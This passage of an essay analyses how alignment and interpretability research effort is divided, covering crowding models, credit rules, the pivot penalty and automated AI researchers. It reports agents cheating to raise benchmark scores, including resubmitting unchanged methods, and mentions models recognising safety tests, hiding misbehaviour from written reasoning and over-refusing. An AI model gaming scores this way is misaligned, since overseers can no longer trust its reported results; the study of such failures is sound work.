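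A shortage of ideas fits the record less well, because researchers kept developing new methods after December 2025. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) introduced the J-lens, which shows the concepts a model is ready to put into words at each point in its processing. By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey had built an improved version that also used another group's refinement (*Circuits Updates*, 2026). Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to read what neurons add to the output. New models also give researchers new questions to study. For example, nobody could study how models recognise safety tests until models began to do so. Sparse autoencoders may still be exhausted as a method, even though the wider area is not.

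A mistaken assumption that neurons mix unrelated concepts would explain why the field invested so heavily in autoencoders, which are second networks trained to separate those concepts. If most neurons don't mix concepts, much of that effort was unnecessary. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, still expects to find superposition in the shared channel that carries information between layers, where the need to compress is much greater.

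Correcting the assumption hasn't clearly solved the practical problem, though. Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on safety tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Neurons need no extra training or labels, but they haven't yet consistently beaten the simple methods that autoencoders also failed to beat.

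The last explanation is that the goal of a complete account of the model was too high. Partial understanding was enough to expose Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour in tests, and such results are disappointing only when measured against that goal. On December 3, 2026, ten days after Shone and Dunlap's encouraging results, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had also moved away from decomposing whole models, mainly towards work likely to help with safety within 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include the growing need to investigate real incidents and to catch misbehaviour that models don't mention in their written reasoning, and such urgent problems can make a complete account too distant a goal even if it is possible.

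A mistaken assumption and an overambitious goal explain most of the field's record. The assumption led researchers to work on autoencoders, and the goal made useful partial results look like failures. The number of researchers probably increased the effort wasted on the mistake rather than causing it.

### Evidence that would separate them

Google DeepMind's shift away from sparse autoencoders created a chance to test for crowding. If duplication was the problem, the researchers who kept working on them should now each produce more results that other people use. If the method has few useful results left to find, their output should stay low no matter how many colleagues leave. The comparison would have to follow the same people over time, because the most committed researchers are probably the most likely to stay.

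Researchers could test whether avoiding neurons was a mistake by repeating the tasks on which autoencoders failed, using neurons from the same models. Both methods would have to be given the same amount of labelled data and computing power. If neurons succeed, the field lost time by avoiding them. If they fail too, a simple classifier may be enough for these tasks.

Whether full reverse engineering was too ambitious a goal depends on how much the benefits grow as understanding improves. To test this, researchers could explain 10%, then 30%, then 60% of a small model's behaviour, and at each stage look for problems that another team had hidden in it. If most of the benefit arrives by 10%, full reverse engineering would add little to safety. If the hidden problems remain hard to find until 60%, researchers who stop early will miss the most important ones. The result wouldn't settle the question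 for large models, but it would be better evidence than an argument from general principles.

### A failed approach in a busy area

Suppose an area has 100 people, 90 using one method and 10 using another, and the popular method fails. Output per person falls, just as it would if the area were crowded. But if the two methods looked equally promising at the start and returns are logarithmic, the next person would have added nine times as much to the smaller group even before the failure. A funder who saw only the total of 100 and the falling average might send that person to a different area. That would be reasonable if the area were crowded, but a failed method is a reason to try another one, often with the same people and skills.

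The low number of people working on neurons was also weaker evidence against studying them than it seemed. If a hundred researchers avoid a topic after trying it independently, their avoidance is strong evidence, but it adds little if they all relied on the same few papers. Conflicting evidence was available, since *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) had reported clear examples of both single-concept neurons and superposition.

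Nanda and colleagues were therefore wise to leave a method without declaring the area finished. Someone who quit interpretability in 2025 because its most ambitious goal looked unreachable would have missed the J-lens and the neuron results, and so might someone who kept refining autoencoders. Before giving up on an area, a researcher could list the assumptions behind the work that failed and check how well anyone has tested them. Here, one useful check would have been to look for a second circuit like the one from 2019.

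## Why do researchers gather on the same problems, and is it a mistake?

Most interpretability researchers were refining sparse autoencoders while few were studying neurons, but each researcher may still have chosen sensibly. Someone who joins a popular method gets tools, colleagues and readers, and a share of the credit if it works. The field gains only a higher chance of success, and the increase may be close to zero. Philosophers and economists have modelled this difference between what benefits a researcher and what benefits the field. In the simplest models, it does surprisingly little harm. It does more when rewards favour one topic, or when a new approach needs many people before anyone benefits from joining.

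### How sensible choices produce a bad split

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule, either by using X-rays or by building models through guesswork. Everyone agrees X-rays are more likely to work, so every chemist uses them, and they never find the structure because only model-building could have revealed it. No chemist made an error, but the community would have done better if a few of them had built models.

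Kitcher then imagines chemists who mainly want to win a prize. If a method works, everyone using it has an equal chance of winning. As more chemists turn to X-rays, each one's chance shrinks, until someone would have a better chance by switching to model-building, where there are fewer rivals. Ambitious chemists therefore spread out across the two methods, which chemists who cared only about using the best method would not do.

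A small example shows how close researchers come to the best split. Ten researchers work on one problem, and each picks method A or method B. There is an 80% chance that A can work at all, and if it can, each person using it has an even chance of making it work. With n people, A therefore succeeds with probability 0.8(1 − 0.5^n). B has only a 30% chance of being workable, so with m people it succeeds with probability 0.3(1 − 0.5^m). The two methods succeed or fail independently, although Kitcher assumed for simplicity that they could not both succeed. Each successful method earns a prize of the same size, which its users share equally.

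| People on A | People on B | A works | B works | At least one works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 79.9% | 0% | 79.9% |
| 9 | 1 | 79.8% | 15.0% | 82.9% |
| 8 | 2 | 79.7% | 22.5% | 84.3% |
| 7 | 3 | 79.4% | 26.3% | 84.8% |
| 6 | 4 | 78.8% | 28.1% | 84.7% |

The researchers settle with eight on A and two on B. Each person on A expects 10.0% of a prize (79.7% ÷ 8) and would expect 8.8% after moving to B. Each person on B expects 11.3% and would expect 8.9% after moving to A. The best split for the field is seven on A and three on B, but it doesn't last, because someone on B can raise their expected share from 8.8% to 10.0% by moving to A.

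The field loses only half a percentage point. The eighth person on A adds almost nothing, but a third person on B wouldn't add much either, because B matters only when A fails, which happens about a fifth of the time. Even with unlimited people, the chance of success could not exceed 86%.

### What makes the loss larger

Unequal prizes do more harm. If the prize for A is twice the prize for B, perhaps because success with A leads to better jobs, all ten researchers choose A. The chance of success drops to 79.9%, and the chance of failure is about a third higher than under the best split. Starting from equal prizes, a funder can improve the split by raising B's. Raising it by a quarter produces the best split, and even doubling it produces six and four, which is better than the original eight and two.

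The loss also grows if A and B solve separate, equally important problems, because B is then useful whether or not A works. The best split becomes six and four, with 1.07 expected successes. Researchers sharing prizes still settle at eight and two, with 1.02 expected successes, about 4% below the best split.

A bigger workforce hides the problem without solving it. With a hundred researchers, about 73 would choose A and 27 would choose B, and the chance of success would be almost 86%, its ceiling. But ten people divided well between A and B would have reached 84.8%, so the other ninety together add 1.2 points. The serious loss is the work those ninety could have done on a different problem. Kitcher notes that ambition may also help to spread people across whole fields, but that the need to retrain makes it harder to move.

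Researchers can also get stuck when a method needs a critical mass. In Kitcher's second model, returns rise slowly at first, then quickly, then level off. Suppose the ceilings are still 80% for A and 30% for B, and each method needs 20 people to reach its ceiling. If all hundred researchers are on A, each expects 0.8% of a prize. One person alone on B has only a 0.2% chance of success under Kitcher's formula, so nobody moves. Ten people moving together would have a 15% chance, or 1.5% of a prize each, and others would then follow, raising the field's chance of success from 80% to 86%.

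Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group to the new method. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made this kind of switch, though towards several practical projects rather than a single rival method. An area with a few large teams may therefore abandon a poor method more easily than one with many independent researchers, as long as the directors don't all copy each other.

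### Who should get the credit?

Scientists usually give most of the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, even if others were days behind. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argues that this rule steers researchers towards an efficient split between competing methods when a second success would add little for society. It strengthens the incentive to choose the more promising method, because people using the weaker one will often succeed only after someone else has.

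That pull can be too strong. Suppose the ten researchers compete for a single prize, shared equally by everyone on the winning method, and each method is equally likely to finish first when both work. Nine researchers now choose A and one chooses B, and the chance of success falls to 82.9%. The priority rule therefore does worse than separate prizes, at least under these assumptions.

*Mechanisms for (mis)allocating scientific credit* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2011) studies researchers choosing among projects of varying importance and difficulty. If a project's credit matches its importance and is split equally among those who succeed at it, the researchers' choices are generally not the best for the field. Still, even the worst stable outcome achieves more than half of the best possible value.

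Unfair credit can remove the loss entirely. Suppose equally able researchers are ranked by fame, and the most famous person who succeeds at a project gets nearly all the credit for it. A lesser-known researcher then gains only when everyone more famous on the same project fails. In those cases the field would have had no solution without the lesser-known researcher, whose expected credit therefore equals what they add, so they choose the project where they add most. Giving some projects more credit than their importance deserves can have the same effect, as the larger prize for B did.

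No grant committee could set credit so exactly, and the scheme has drawbacks that the model leaves out. Rubin and Schneider (2021) argue that when several people make the same discovery, members of marginalised groups can lose out on credit because of how scientists are connected, even when they are equally skilled. According to *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016), Kleinberg and Oren themselves found many cases in which no way of assigning credit produces the best split of researchers across problems.

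Bergstrom and colleagues add the cost of getting started. In one of their examples, a solution is worth 20, the work displaces other research worth 5 in total, and each entrant pays 4 to set up. Alice works twice as fast as Bob. Alone, she expects to gain 11. If Bob joins, he expects to gain 1 and her expected gain falls to 6. Their combined gain is 4 lower than Alice's alone because of Bob's set-up cost, but they expect to finish in two thirds of the time she would take. Whether Bob should join depends on how much society values a faster answer, which could be a great deal for an urgent safety problem.

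They also find that publishing partial results can slow a solution. Some scientists take the credit for the easy stages and leave, when they would have stayed if only a full solution earned credit. Alignment researchers who post preliminary findings hope to reduce duplication, and early sharing does reduce it, but a funder may have to pay separately for the hard final stage.

Romero's more basic objection, in *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017), is that Kitcher and Strevens's case for the priority rule, which rewards the first discoverer, relies on findings that hold up when others repeat the work. Many don't, and the rule gives researchers little reason to check. If one team reports that a method catches deceptive models, a second team that confirms it may get hardly any credit, even though a company should want that confirmation before relying on the method.

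### Why the best areas attract too many people

Kitcher's chemists all work on one problem, while Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, ask how researchers divide themselves among many problems of different value. They assume a fixed number of researchers who know what each solution is worth. They also assume that a solution is worth as much to whoever finds it as to society, so the result doesn't depend on companies paying for the wrong things. Everyone working on a problem is equally likely to solve it first, and whoever does collects its full value.

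Researchers join the problem with the highest average return, or expected reward per person, and keep moving until that average is the same across problems. The field does best when the marginal return, which is what one more researcher would add, is the same across problems. That usually requires a different division of researchers among the problems.

Average and marginal returns rank areas the same way if λ, the exponent on the number of researchers, is the same constant in every area, because the marginal return is then λ times the average everywhere. But the chance of solving a problem can't exceed 100%, so λ must eventually fall as more people join. In the ten-person example with separate problems, the average returns are similar with eight people on A and two on B, at 10.0 and 11.3 percentage points. But the eighth person on A adds only 0.3 points, while a third on B would add 3.8.

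Competition therefore sends too many people to the most rewarding problems and too few to the rest. A problem can be rewarding because it is easy or cheap to work on, so researchers may crowd around modest questions. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, likewise conclude that firms race for easy but less valuable discoveries. They add that patents and prizes may not fix this, because a good policy would have to account for the discoveries that firms could have made instead.

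Hopenhayn and Squintani estimate that when researchers cannot change problems once they have chosen, the best allocation is worth up to about 20% more than the competitive one. The gap is that large when a few problems are worth far more than most, and it shrinks if values are more equal or even more uneven. These are rough calculations from an assumed spread of values, not measurements of a real field.

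When researchers can move on after a discovery, there are two further losses. One arises because a good problem left unsolved this year will still be there next year. Suppose there are two researchers and two problems, one worth 3 and the other worth 1. In a given period, one person working on a problem has a 3/8 chance of solving it, and two people have a 1/2 chance.

| First-period choice | Expected value, first period | Expected value, second period | Total |
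|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the valuable problem | 1.50 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| One on each | 1.50 | 1.05 | 2.55 |

Splitting up is slightly better because it leaves better problems for later. But whoever takes the lesser problem expects 0.90 over the two periods instead of 1.25, so both researchers choose the more valuable one.

The other loss comes from having to change problems. When somebody solves a problem, everyone else working on it has to start again on another, so crowding around a valuable problem makes this loss larger. In the long run, people crowd into the better problems until the losses from switching cancel out the advantage of working on them. The total value of research then falls to what it would be if everyone worked on the least valuable problem that anyone still chooses. Hopenhayn and Squintani think these later losses can be orders of magnitude larger than the first kind.

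The argument for saving good problems is weaker in alignment. If a problem has to be solved before companies build much more capable systems, postponing it may leave too little time to solve it. Alignment researchers also disagree about which problems are valuable, so they spread out more than the model predicts. They still lose effort when someone else solves their problem and they have to abandon it.

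Hopenhayn and Squintani say the losses arise because nobody owns an unsolved problem. They suggest rewarding people more for working on less attractive problems, through grants, prizes or academic tenure. An alignment funder could also commission one team to answer a question and announce the commission, which would give others a reason to choose a different question.

### Do scientists play safe?

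Crowding would do less harm if researchers took enough risks within a popular area. Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015) studied the links between chemicals that scientists had reported in millions of biomedical papers. Scientists mostly studied well-known chemicals, and their choices became more conservative over time. In simulations, making riskier choices uncovered the links in a mature area more efficiently. But the simulations could use links that scientists had eventually found, and a scientist choosing an experiment doesn't know which untested links are real.

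A researcher who needs a steady supply of papers has good reason to be cautious. Ready-made data also draw researchers to the same problems. If one question comes with a public dataset and another needs six months of data collection, the first will attract more people even if the second matters more. In alignment, a test that runs on any downloadable model is much easier to work on than a question about how a company's staff use its unreleased model. The logic of Hopenhayn and Squintani's model suggests that the easy question will attract too many people, even after allowing for the fact that it takes less work. Paying someone to build the missing dataset may then do more good than funding another paper on the existing one.

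Competition can also make researchers take more risks. *How competition propels scientific risk-taking* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2025) models scientists competing for a limited number of prizes, such as university posts, where riskier projects yield more impressive results if they succeed. Someone whose rivals all choose safe projects can beat them with a slightly riskier one, so everyone moves towards risk. In the model, if a large field has prizes for a quarter of its scientists, everyone ends up choosing a project with a 25% chance of success.

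Researchers who can opt out behave differently. Suppose a prestigious journal has room for a quarter of the field's papers. If publishing there is worth twice as much as publishing elsewhere, half the researchers choose projects with a 50% chance of success and the other half choose ones that are certain to work. If it is worth five times as much, everybody chooses projects with a 25% chance. A junior researcher looking for a permanent job may therefore want to take more risk than a supervisor who already has one.

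Both results can hold, because researchers who need regular output have reason to be cautious, while those competing for a few large prizes have reason to take risks. But a risky project isn't necessarily neglected, since a hundred people can all try ambitious versions of the same idea. A funder who wants variety therefore has to look at which topics people choose as well as how much risk they take.

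### When gathering is the right choice

Researchers sometimes gather on a problem because it is promising. In the ten-person example, seven is the best number of people to put on A, even though the seventh adds very little.

Hopenhayn and Squintani also describe a case where everyone should work on the same problem. If researchers don't duplicate each other's work and can switch problems freely, they should all work on the most valuable problem until it is solved, then move on to the next. Competition produces this outcome under those conditions. A team with a shared plan and good communication comes closer to them than a hundred researchers working separately, so the same number of people can be too many in one area and about right in another.

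Several people working on the same question can check each other. Suppose three teams each build a test that misses 20% of deceptive models. If the tests fail independently, all three will miss only 0.8% of those models. But if they rely on the same dataset or mistaken assumption, they may all miss the same 20%, and the extra teams add little safety. Many interpretability researchers used sparse autoencoders, but that gave little protection against an error in the idea behind them.

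Shared tools are also worth building only if enough people use them. If software takes a year to write and saves each user a month, it saves time overall only if more than twelve people use it. A crowded method may have good tools because many people work on it, and those tools make it look more promising to newcomers than it would if the alternatives had received as much work. Comparing two methods fairly may require building decent tools for the less popular one first.

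Researchers also lose time when they leave a crowded area. In the case of the Soviet mathematicians, those who changed subjects went years without publishing. Moving someone from an overcrowded method to a nearly empty one helps only if the field gains more from the move than it loses during that time.

### What alignment researchers say about their incentives

Evidence about incentives in alignment comes mostly from researchers' own accounts, and those with a complaint are probably more likely to speak. Some say that jobs and funding both discourage ambitious research. Others agree about jobs, because AI companies steer their staff towards the company's current priorities, but disagree about funding. An employee of Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder, could quickly list about $40 million in grants over roughly a year for ambitious mathematical work by people trying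 to reduce the risk of misaligned AI. Ambitious proposals are still hard to judge, because they seldom have short-term milestones and few people can evaluate them.

Company review also affects the choice of topic. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that this shaped which projects people were willing to start. Researchers have little reason to spend a year on a paper they expect the company to block. If this is common, researchers inside companies will gather on topics that are safe to publish. Outsiders willing to study less flattering topics often lack access to the models.

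Outside companies, many alignment researchers don't use the usual academic channels. According to David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, non-academic researchers who don't publish in machine learning venues say that they already work with everyone they want to talk to, don't know how to write such papers, or are too busy. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability consequently "reinvent" existing methods. If they are right, a count of alignment researchers misses this duplication, because the earlier work came from people outside the field.

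Several people have attributed the growth of interpretability research to the influence of funders and teachers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave a more lighthearted explanation of why academics joined: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Both accounts are plausible, but neither distinguishes the influence of money from that of a sincere belief, common at the time, that the research would work.

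Training may also narrow the field. In 2025 one critic counted more than 20 full-time fellowships that prepared people for AI safety work, only three of them for non-researchers. Those three accepted at most 2% of applicants. The critic also cites a survey in which 25 leaders in effective altruism ranked leadership, policy expertise and media engagement highest among the skills they wanted to recruit. One experienced hirer replied that teaching a researcher to manage people is easier than teaching a manager enough technical knowledge to set priorities. If so, research fellowships also produce some of the missing leaders, though probably fewer advocates and communicators.

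Transformer argues that close ties between funders and researchers let a few ideas dominate, and it discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. Those ties save time, because people can judge a colleague's work without months of review, but they also concentrate the power to set prizes. A funder that supports much of a field can draw people to a neglected method by paying a little more for it, as the larger prize drew people to B. If the funder misjudges which method deserves the money, many of its grantees will make the same mistake.

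## How do automated researchers change what another person adds?

A funder can now buy alignment research without hiring a researcher. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, can read the literature, propose a training method, run the experiment and try again. Where a test score shows whether a method worked, they do this so cheaply that one more person may add little. They are less reliable at judging which research is worth doing, and somebody still has to check their results.

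### Ten measurable failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a shared survey of earlier research, wrote a short paper describing a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score based on three to five benchmarks. It then posted the result to a shared forum, where the other agents could reuse the code. The rules forbade training on benchmark questions or on answers from a stronger model, and a method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

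For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, agents using Claude Sonnet 5 brought the alignment score of an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 to 65% in about 60 hours. The version Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72%.

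For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the researchers closed 20%.

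The contest was uneven because the human researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method shared the core mechanism of training the model to give the same answer with or without pressure. The agents' advantage there probably came from refining the idea many times.

Agents can refine work cheaply. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour to run an agent and $150 an hour for a researcher, so five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, about as much as six and a half hours of a researcher's time. The agent figures exclude the cost of the chips that trained the models. In the earlier *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic's *Automated alignment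 researchers* reports that this project cost $22 per hour of agent work, including training, or about $18,000 for 800 hours.

Chen and colleagues also came close to measuring the marginal return to a human idea. They compared 30 new runs started from the researchers' ideas with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so a researcher's idea added little for agents that had already read the literature. But people wrote that literature, so the result doesn't show that agents could manage without human research.

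### Did the agents repeat each other?

The agents mostly settled on one kind of method for each failure. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals involved training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The agents seem to have followed the dominant approach in the published literature, as people often do.

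Different starting points didn't stop agents from converging on similar methods. In one experiment on jailbreaks, the five agents on some teams each started with a different human idea. At first, these teams' proposals were about as varied as an even split among 3.7 families of methods, compared with 2.8 for teams that shared one idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 proposals, and by the second half of the run the figure was about 1.3 for every kind of team.

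Similar proposals aren't necessarily duplicates, because agents could build on each other's code. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum from a sycophancy run, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 23% to 17%. But they tried each condition only once, and repeated runs varied by more than this difference. The variety of proposals also had no clear relation to the score.

Returns to further attempts fell quickly. On average, a run reached about 80% of its final score in its first quarter. In a week-long run on a larger model, the agents found the winning method 80 hours before the end, and their next 112 submissions produced nothing better. Returns could fall this way even if the agents still had good ideas left. If each attempt's score were a random draw from a bell curve centred on the untrained model, the best of the first 37 attempts would reach, on average, about 80%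 of the level of the best of 150. Either way, another attempt at the same benchmarks is unlikely to help much, whether an agent or a person makes it.

A funder can at least order agents to try more varied ideas. In two further runs, Chen and colleagues rejected any proposal that another AI model judged too predictable. The winning methods were more novel than before and scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, the novel method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

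### Can models judge which research is worth doing?

Agents that choose their own research need to recognise a good proposal. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can do this, using 92 pairs of AI safety proposals written by a model. Ten researchers rated the proposals, and the models predicted which one in each pair a researcher preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

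With 92 pairs, a model guessing at random will usually score between 40% and 60%. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if they had all guessed independently, the best would have scored about 60%. Fable 5 may still have some skill, because its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer. The other 18 models scored within the range expected from guessing, the lowest at about 41%, so the results give little reason to think that models are steadily improving at this task.

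The gap between 60% and 77% is probably too large to be luck, although the 92 pairs reuse only 50 proposals and so provide less information than 92 independent pairs would. The test suggests that models fall short of experienced researchers on these pairs, but it is too small to rank the models or detect modest progress.

It is also weak evidence of how well people judge research. The 77% applies to pairs where one researcher was very confident and rated the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Without that selection, and before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time. They often disagreed about how well a technique would work or how much weight to give importance, tractability and novelty. A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a model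 that predicted their results better than the researchers did could have scored lower as a result.

Models do better when someone else has chosen the problem. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best expert attempts with less than half the computing power (an estimated 2.3 times less, 95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Each of its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The problems were typical of general AI development, so the result may not apply to alignment questions that are harder to define.

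### When agents replace people and when they need them

Whether agents lower a person's marginal return depends on whether the agents work independently or make each person more productive. Suppose ten people work in an area, and agents raise its output to what a hundred people would have produced. The agents could independently do the work of 90 more people, or they could make each of the ten people ten times as productive, in which case a newcomer would get the same help. The table compares the marginal return to one more person in each case, using the logarithmic and square-root curves from earlier with importance (k) set to 1.

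| | Logarithmic returns | Square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Agents add the work of 90 people | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Agents make each person ten times as productive | 0.10 | 0.50 |

In the second row, the newcomer adds a tenth or a third of what they did before. In the third row, they add as much as before or about three times more. The area has ten people in every row, so you can't tell these cases apart by counting people.

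Work on the ten measurable failures looks most like the second row. Once the benchmarks exist, agents can propose, test and improve methods with little human help. People still add something by anticipating how a high score could mislead. In one week-long run, the highest-scoring submission more than doubled the eventual winner's score, but it also refused harmless requests more often, so it failed a check that people had set up in advance.

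Ill-defined problems look more like the third row, because an agent has no score to measure its success by. For example, a company may need to know whether a future model will hide its aims in situations that nobody has tested. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research on such questions could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Agents built on the same model share its training and data, so many can make the same mistake. Human researchers share biases too, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge. Still, a person who checks the work using a different method may add more than another hundred copies of the agent that produced it.

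Checking automated research can be slow. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* presents three case studies from Arcadia Impact and describes runs that each produced a couple of hundred sets of proposed code changes, full of jargon. Researchers who looked through the logs often formed wrong impressions. The agents sometimes cheated to raise their scores or misunderstood the purpose of the task. Cheating was rarer in the ten-failure study, where monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 proposed methods, mostly because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance.

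Suppose a result takes a person four days to produce and one day to check. Someone working alone then finishes one checked result a week. If agents produce the results and the person only checks them, the person can finish five a week. If the agents' work is so hard to follow that checking each result takes four days, the person finishes 1.25 a week, barely more than they would alone.

People who can check results may then become the scarce resource. If each check takes a day, ten people can check 50 results a week. If agents already produce 500, more agents add nothing unless their work is better, but an eleventh person adds five checked results. How much that person adds depends on whether they are skilled enough to find the errors. Newcomers may have fewer chances to gain that skill if agents take over the well-defined projects people usually learn from, so a funder may have to pay for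 training projects that an agent could do more cheaply.

### Would automation make crowding worse?

James Evans, who co-wrote the study of large fields discussed earlier, and his colleagues analyzed 41 million papers in a January 2026 *Nature* article. They found that AI use raises individual scientists' output but narrows the range of topics scientists study. Scientists choose whether to use AI, so some of the extra output may come from which scientists adopt it rather than from AI itself. The study also covers scientists using AI in their own work, and agents that run whole projects may have different effects.

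Something similar could happen in alignment because agents work best on problems with a benchmark. Chen and colleagues note that new or rare failures often have none. Other failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so there is time for far fewer attempts than with a 30-minute experiment. A researcher who needs publications could use agents to produce many papers on measurable failures, and would have little reason to spend a year on a question that agents can't help with. Researchers would each produce more, but the field as a whole would study a narrower range of topics.

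Duplicated work matters less when it costs $4 an hour, but it can still use up readers' attention. The agents in the ten-failure study wrote 1,601 short papers, more than the number of safety papers the three conferences counted earlier have accepted so far in 2026. Nobody has to read all 1,601, because the benchmarks show which methods did best. The same number of automated papers on an ill-defined problem would have no such ranking, so readers could easily miss a good one.

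Automation could also reduce crowding among human researchers if they leave measurable problems to agents and move to those agents handle badly. Wen and colleagues say that alignment has far more exciting research directions than researchers to pursue them, so people who move should find less crowded areas to work in. But people will move only if employers and funders reward work that produces fewer papers.

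A person can also turn an ill-defined problem into a measurable one that agents can take over. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, suggests using automated researchers to test and improve the methods people would use to check the harder work. The choice of measure matters a lot. When agents optimised a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads), they closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. The resulting method closed only 2% of the gap on a second benchmark for the same failure and widened it by 12% on a third. A person who builds several good tests for a neglected failure may therefore add more than someone who proposes another fix for a failure that agents can already measure.

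## When should a researcher or funder move to another problem?

Staffing a neglected area usually means moving researchers from other work. They lose some of the advantage of knowing their subject well, so their first results in the new area tend to be weaker. The move is worthwhile only if the new area is sufficiently better and they have enough working years left to make up the loss. In alignment, the number of years left is unusually uncertain, because forecasters disagree about whether AI will replace human researchers in 2027 or much later.

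### The pivot penalty

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, measured how far researchers move from their earlier work and what happens to their impact. The team includes Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, who studied races between biologists, and Benjamin Jones, who proposed the burden of knowledge. They compared the journals that a new paper cites with the journals its author had cited over the previous three years:

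pivot size = 1 − (x · y) ÷ (|x| × |y|)

Here x and y are the counts of how often the new paper and the earlier ones cite each journal. The fraction, called cosine similarity, is 1 when each journal's share of citations is the same in both and 0 when they have no journal in common. Suppose 80% of an author's earlier references were to journal P and 20% to journal Q, and a new paper reverses those shares. The similarity is 0.32/0.68, or 0.47, so the pivot size is 1 − 0.47, or 0.53.

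Hill and colleagues compared 25.8 million papers by how far each was from its author's earlier work. Of the closest papers, 7.4% ranked in the top 5% by citations for their field and year, compared with 2.2% of the furthest. The penalty for moving further from earlier work has grown over the past five decades, as we would expect if newcomers to a field have more and more to learn.

Part of the gap comes from differences between people, since weaker researchers may change topics more often. When Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person, the penalty was smaller but did not disappear. People may also move when they have run out of good ideas, and would then have done badly on any topic. The researchers therefore also looked at events that pushed or pulled people towards new topics, such as the retraction of earlier papers and the arrival of COVID-19, and found the penalty in both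 cases.

Researchers who move may instead lose citations because nobody in the new area knows them, even if their work is just as good. If so, the penalty should be smaller where reputation matters less. Hill and colleagues measured the value of about 800,000 patents owned by listed companies by how the company's share price moved on the day the patent was issued. Patents further from the inventor's earlier work were worth less, although investors have little reason to care whether an inventor is well known in a specialty. Early-career researchers, who have less of a reputation to lose, also faced a penalty. Reputation may still explain some of the lost citations, but probably not all.

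Citations measure how other researchers receive a paper, not how much good it does. A researcher who moves from a crowded area to a nearly empty one will have fewer colleagues to cite them, even if their work is more useful. Comparing papers within the same field corrects for this only roughly, because the study divides all of science into 154 fields and alignment isn't one of them.

The measure would also miss many moves within alignment. An interpretability paper and a control paper may cite the same three conferences, so a researcher who switches from one area to the other would seem to have hardly moved. That may be accurate if the two areas need similar skills. A biologist who takes up alignment is making a much longer move, and the 2.2% figure is more relevant to them.

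### When staying costs more than moving

A researcher who spends two years on another problem becomes less specialised but keeps most of their experience with the first, at least until the subject changes. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (Alnor, 2026) compares a postdoc whose five papers are all on heart transplants with a professor who has 25 papers on heart transplants and 25 on other topics, and who is therefore less specialised but more experienced. In nearly a million biomedical papers, a team's experience with a topic was more strongly associated with citations than its specialisation was. A newcomer can also draw on the experience of others by joining a team that already knows the topic.

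Concentrating on one topic for a while still seems to help. In biomedicine, *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* reports 25.7% more citations per paper for each standard deviation of extra specialisation within a period. The reward was smaller later in careers. Alnor notes that researchers in this study also gained when they changed topics between three-year periods. These results favour working on one topic for several years and then moving to another, rather than switching constantly or never leaving.

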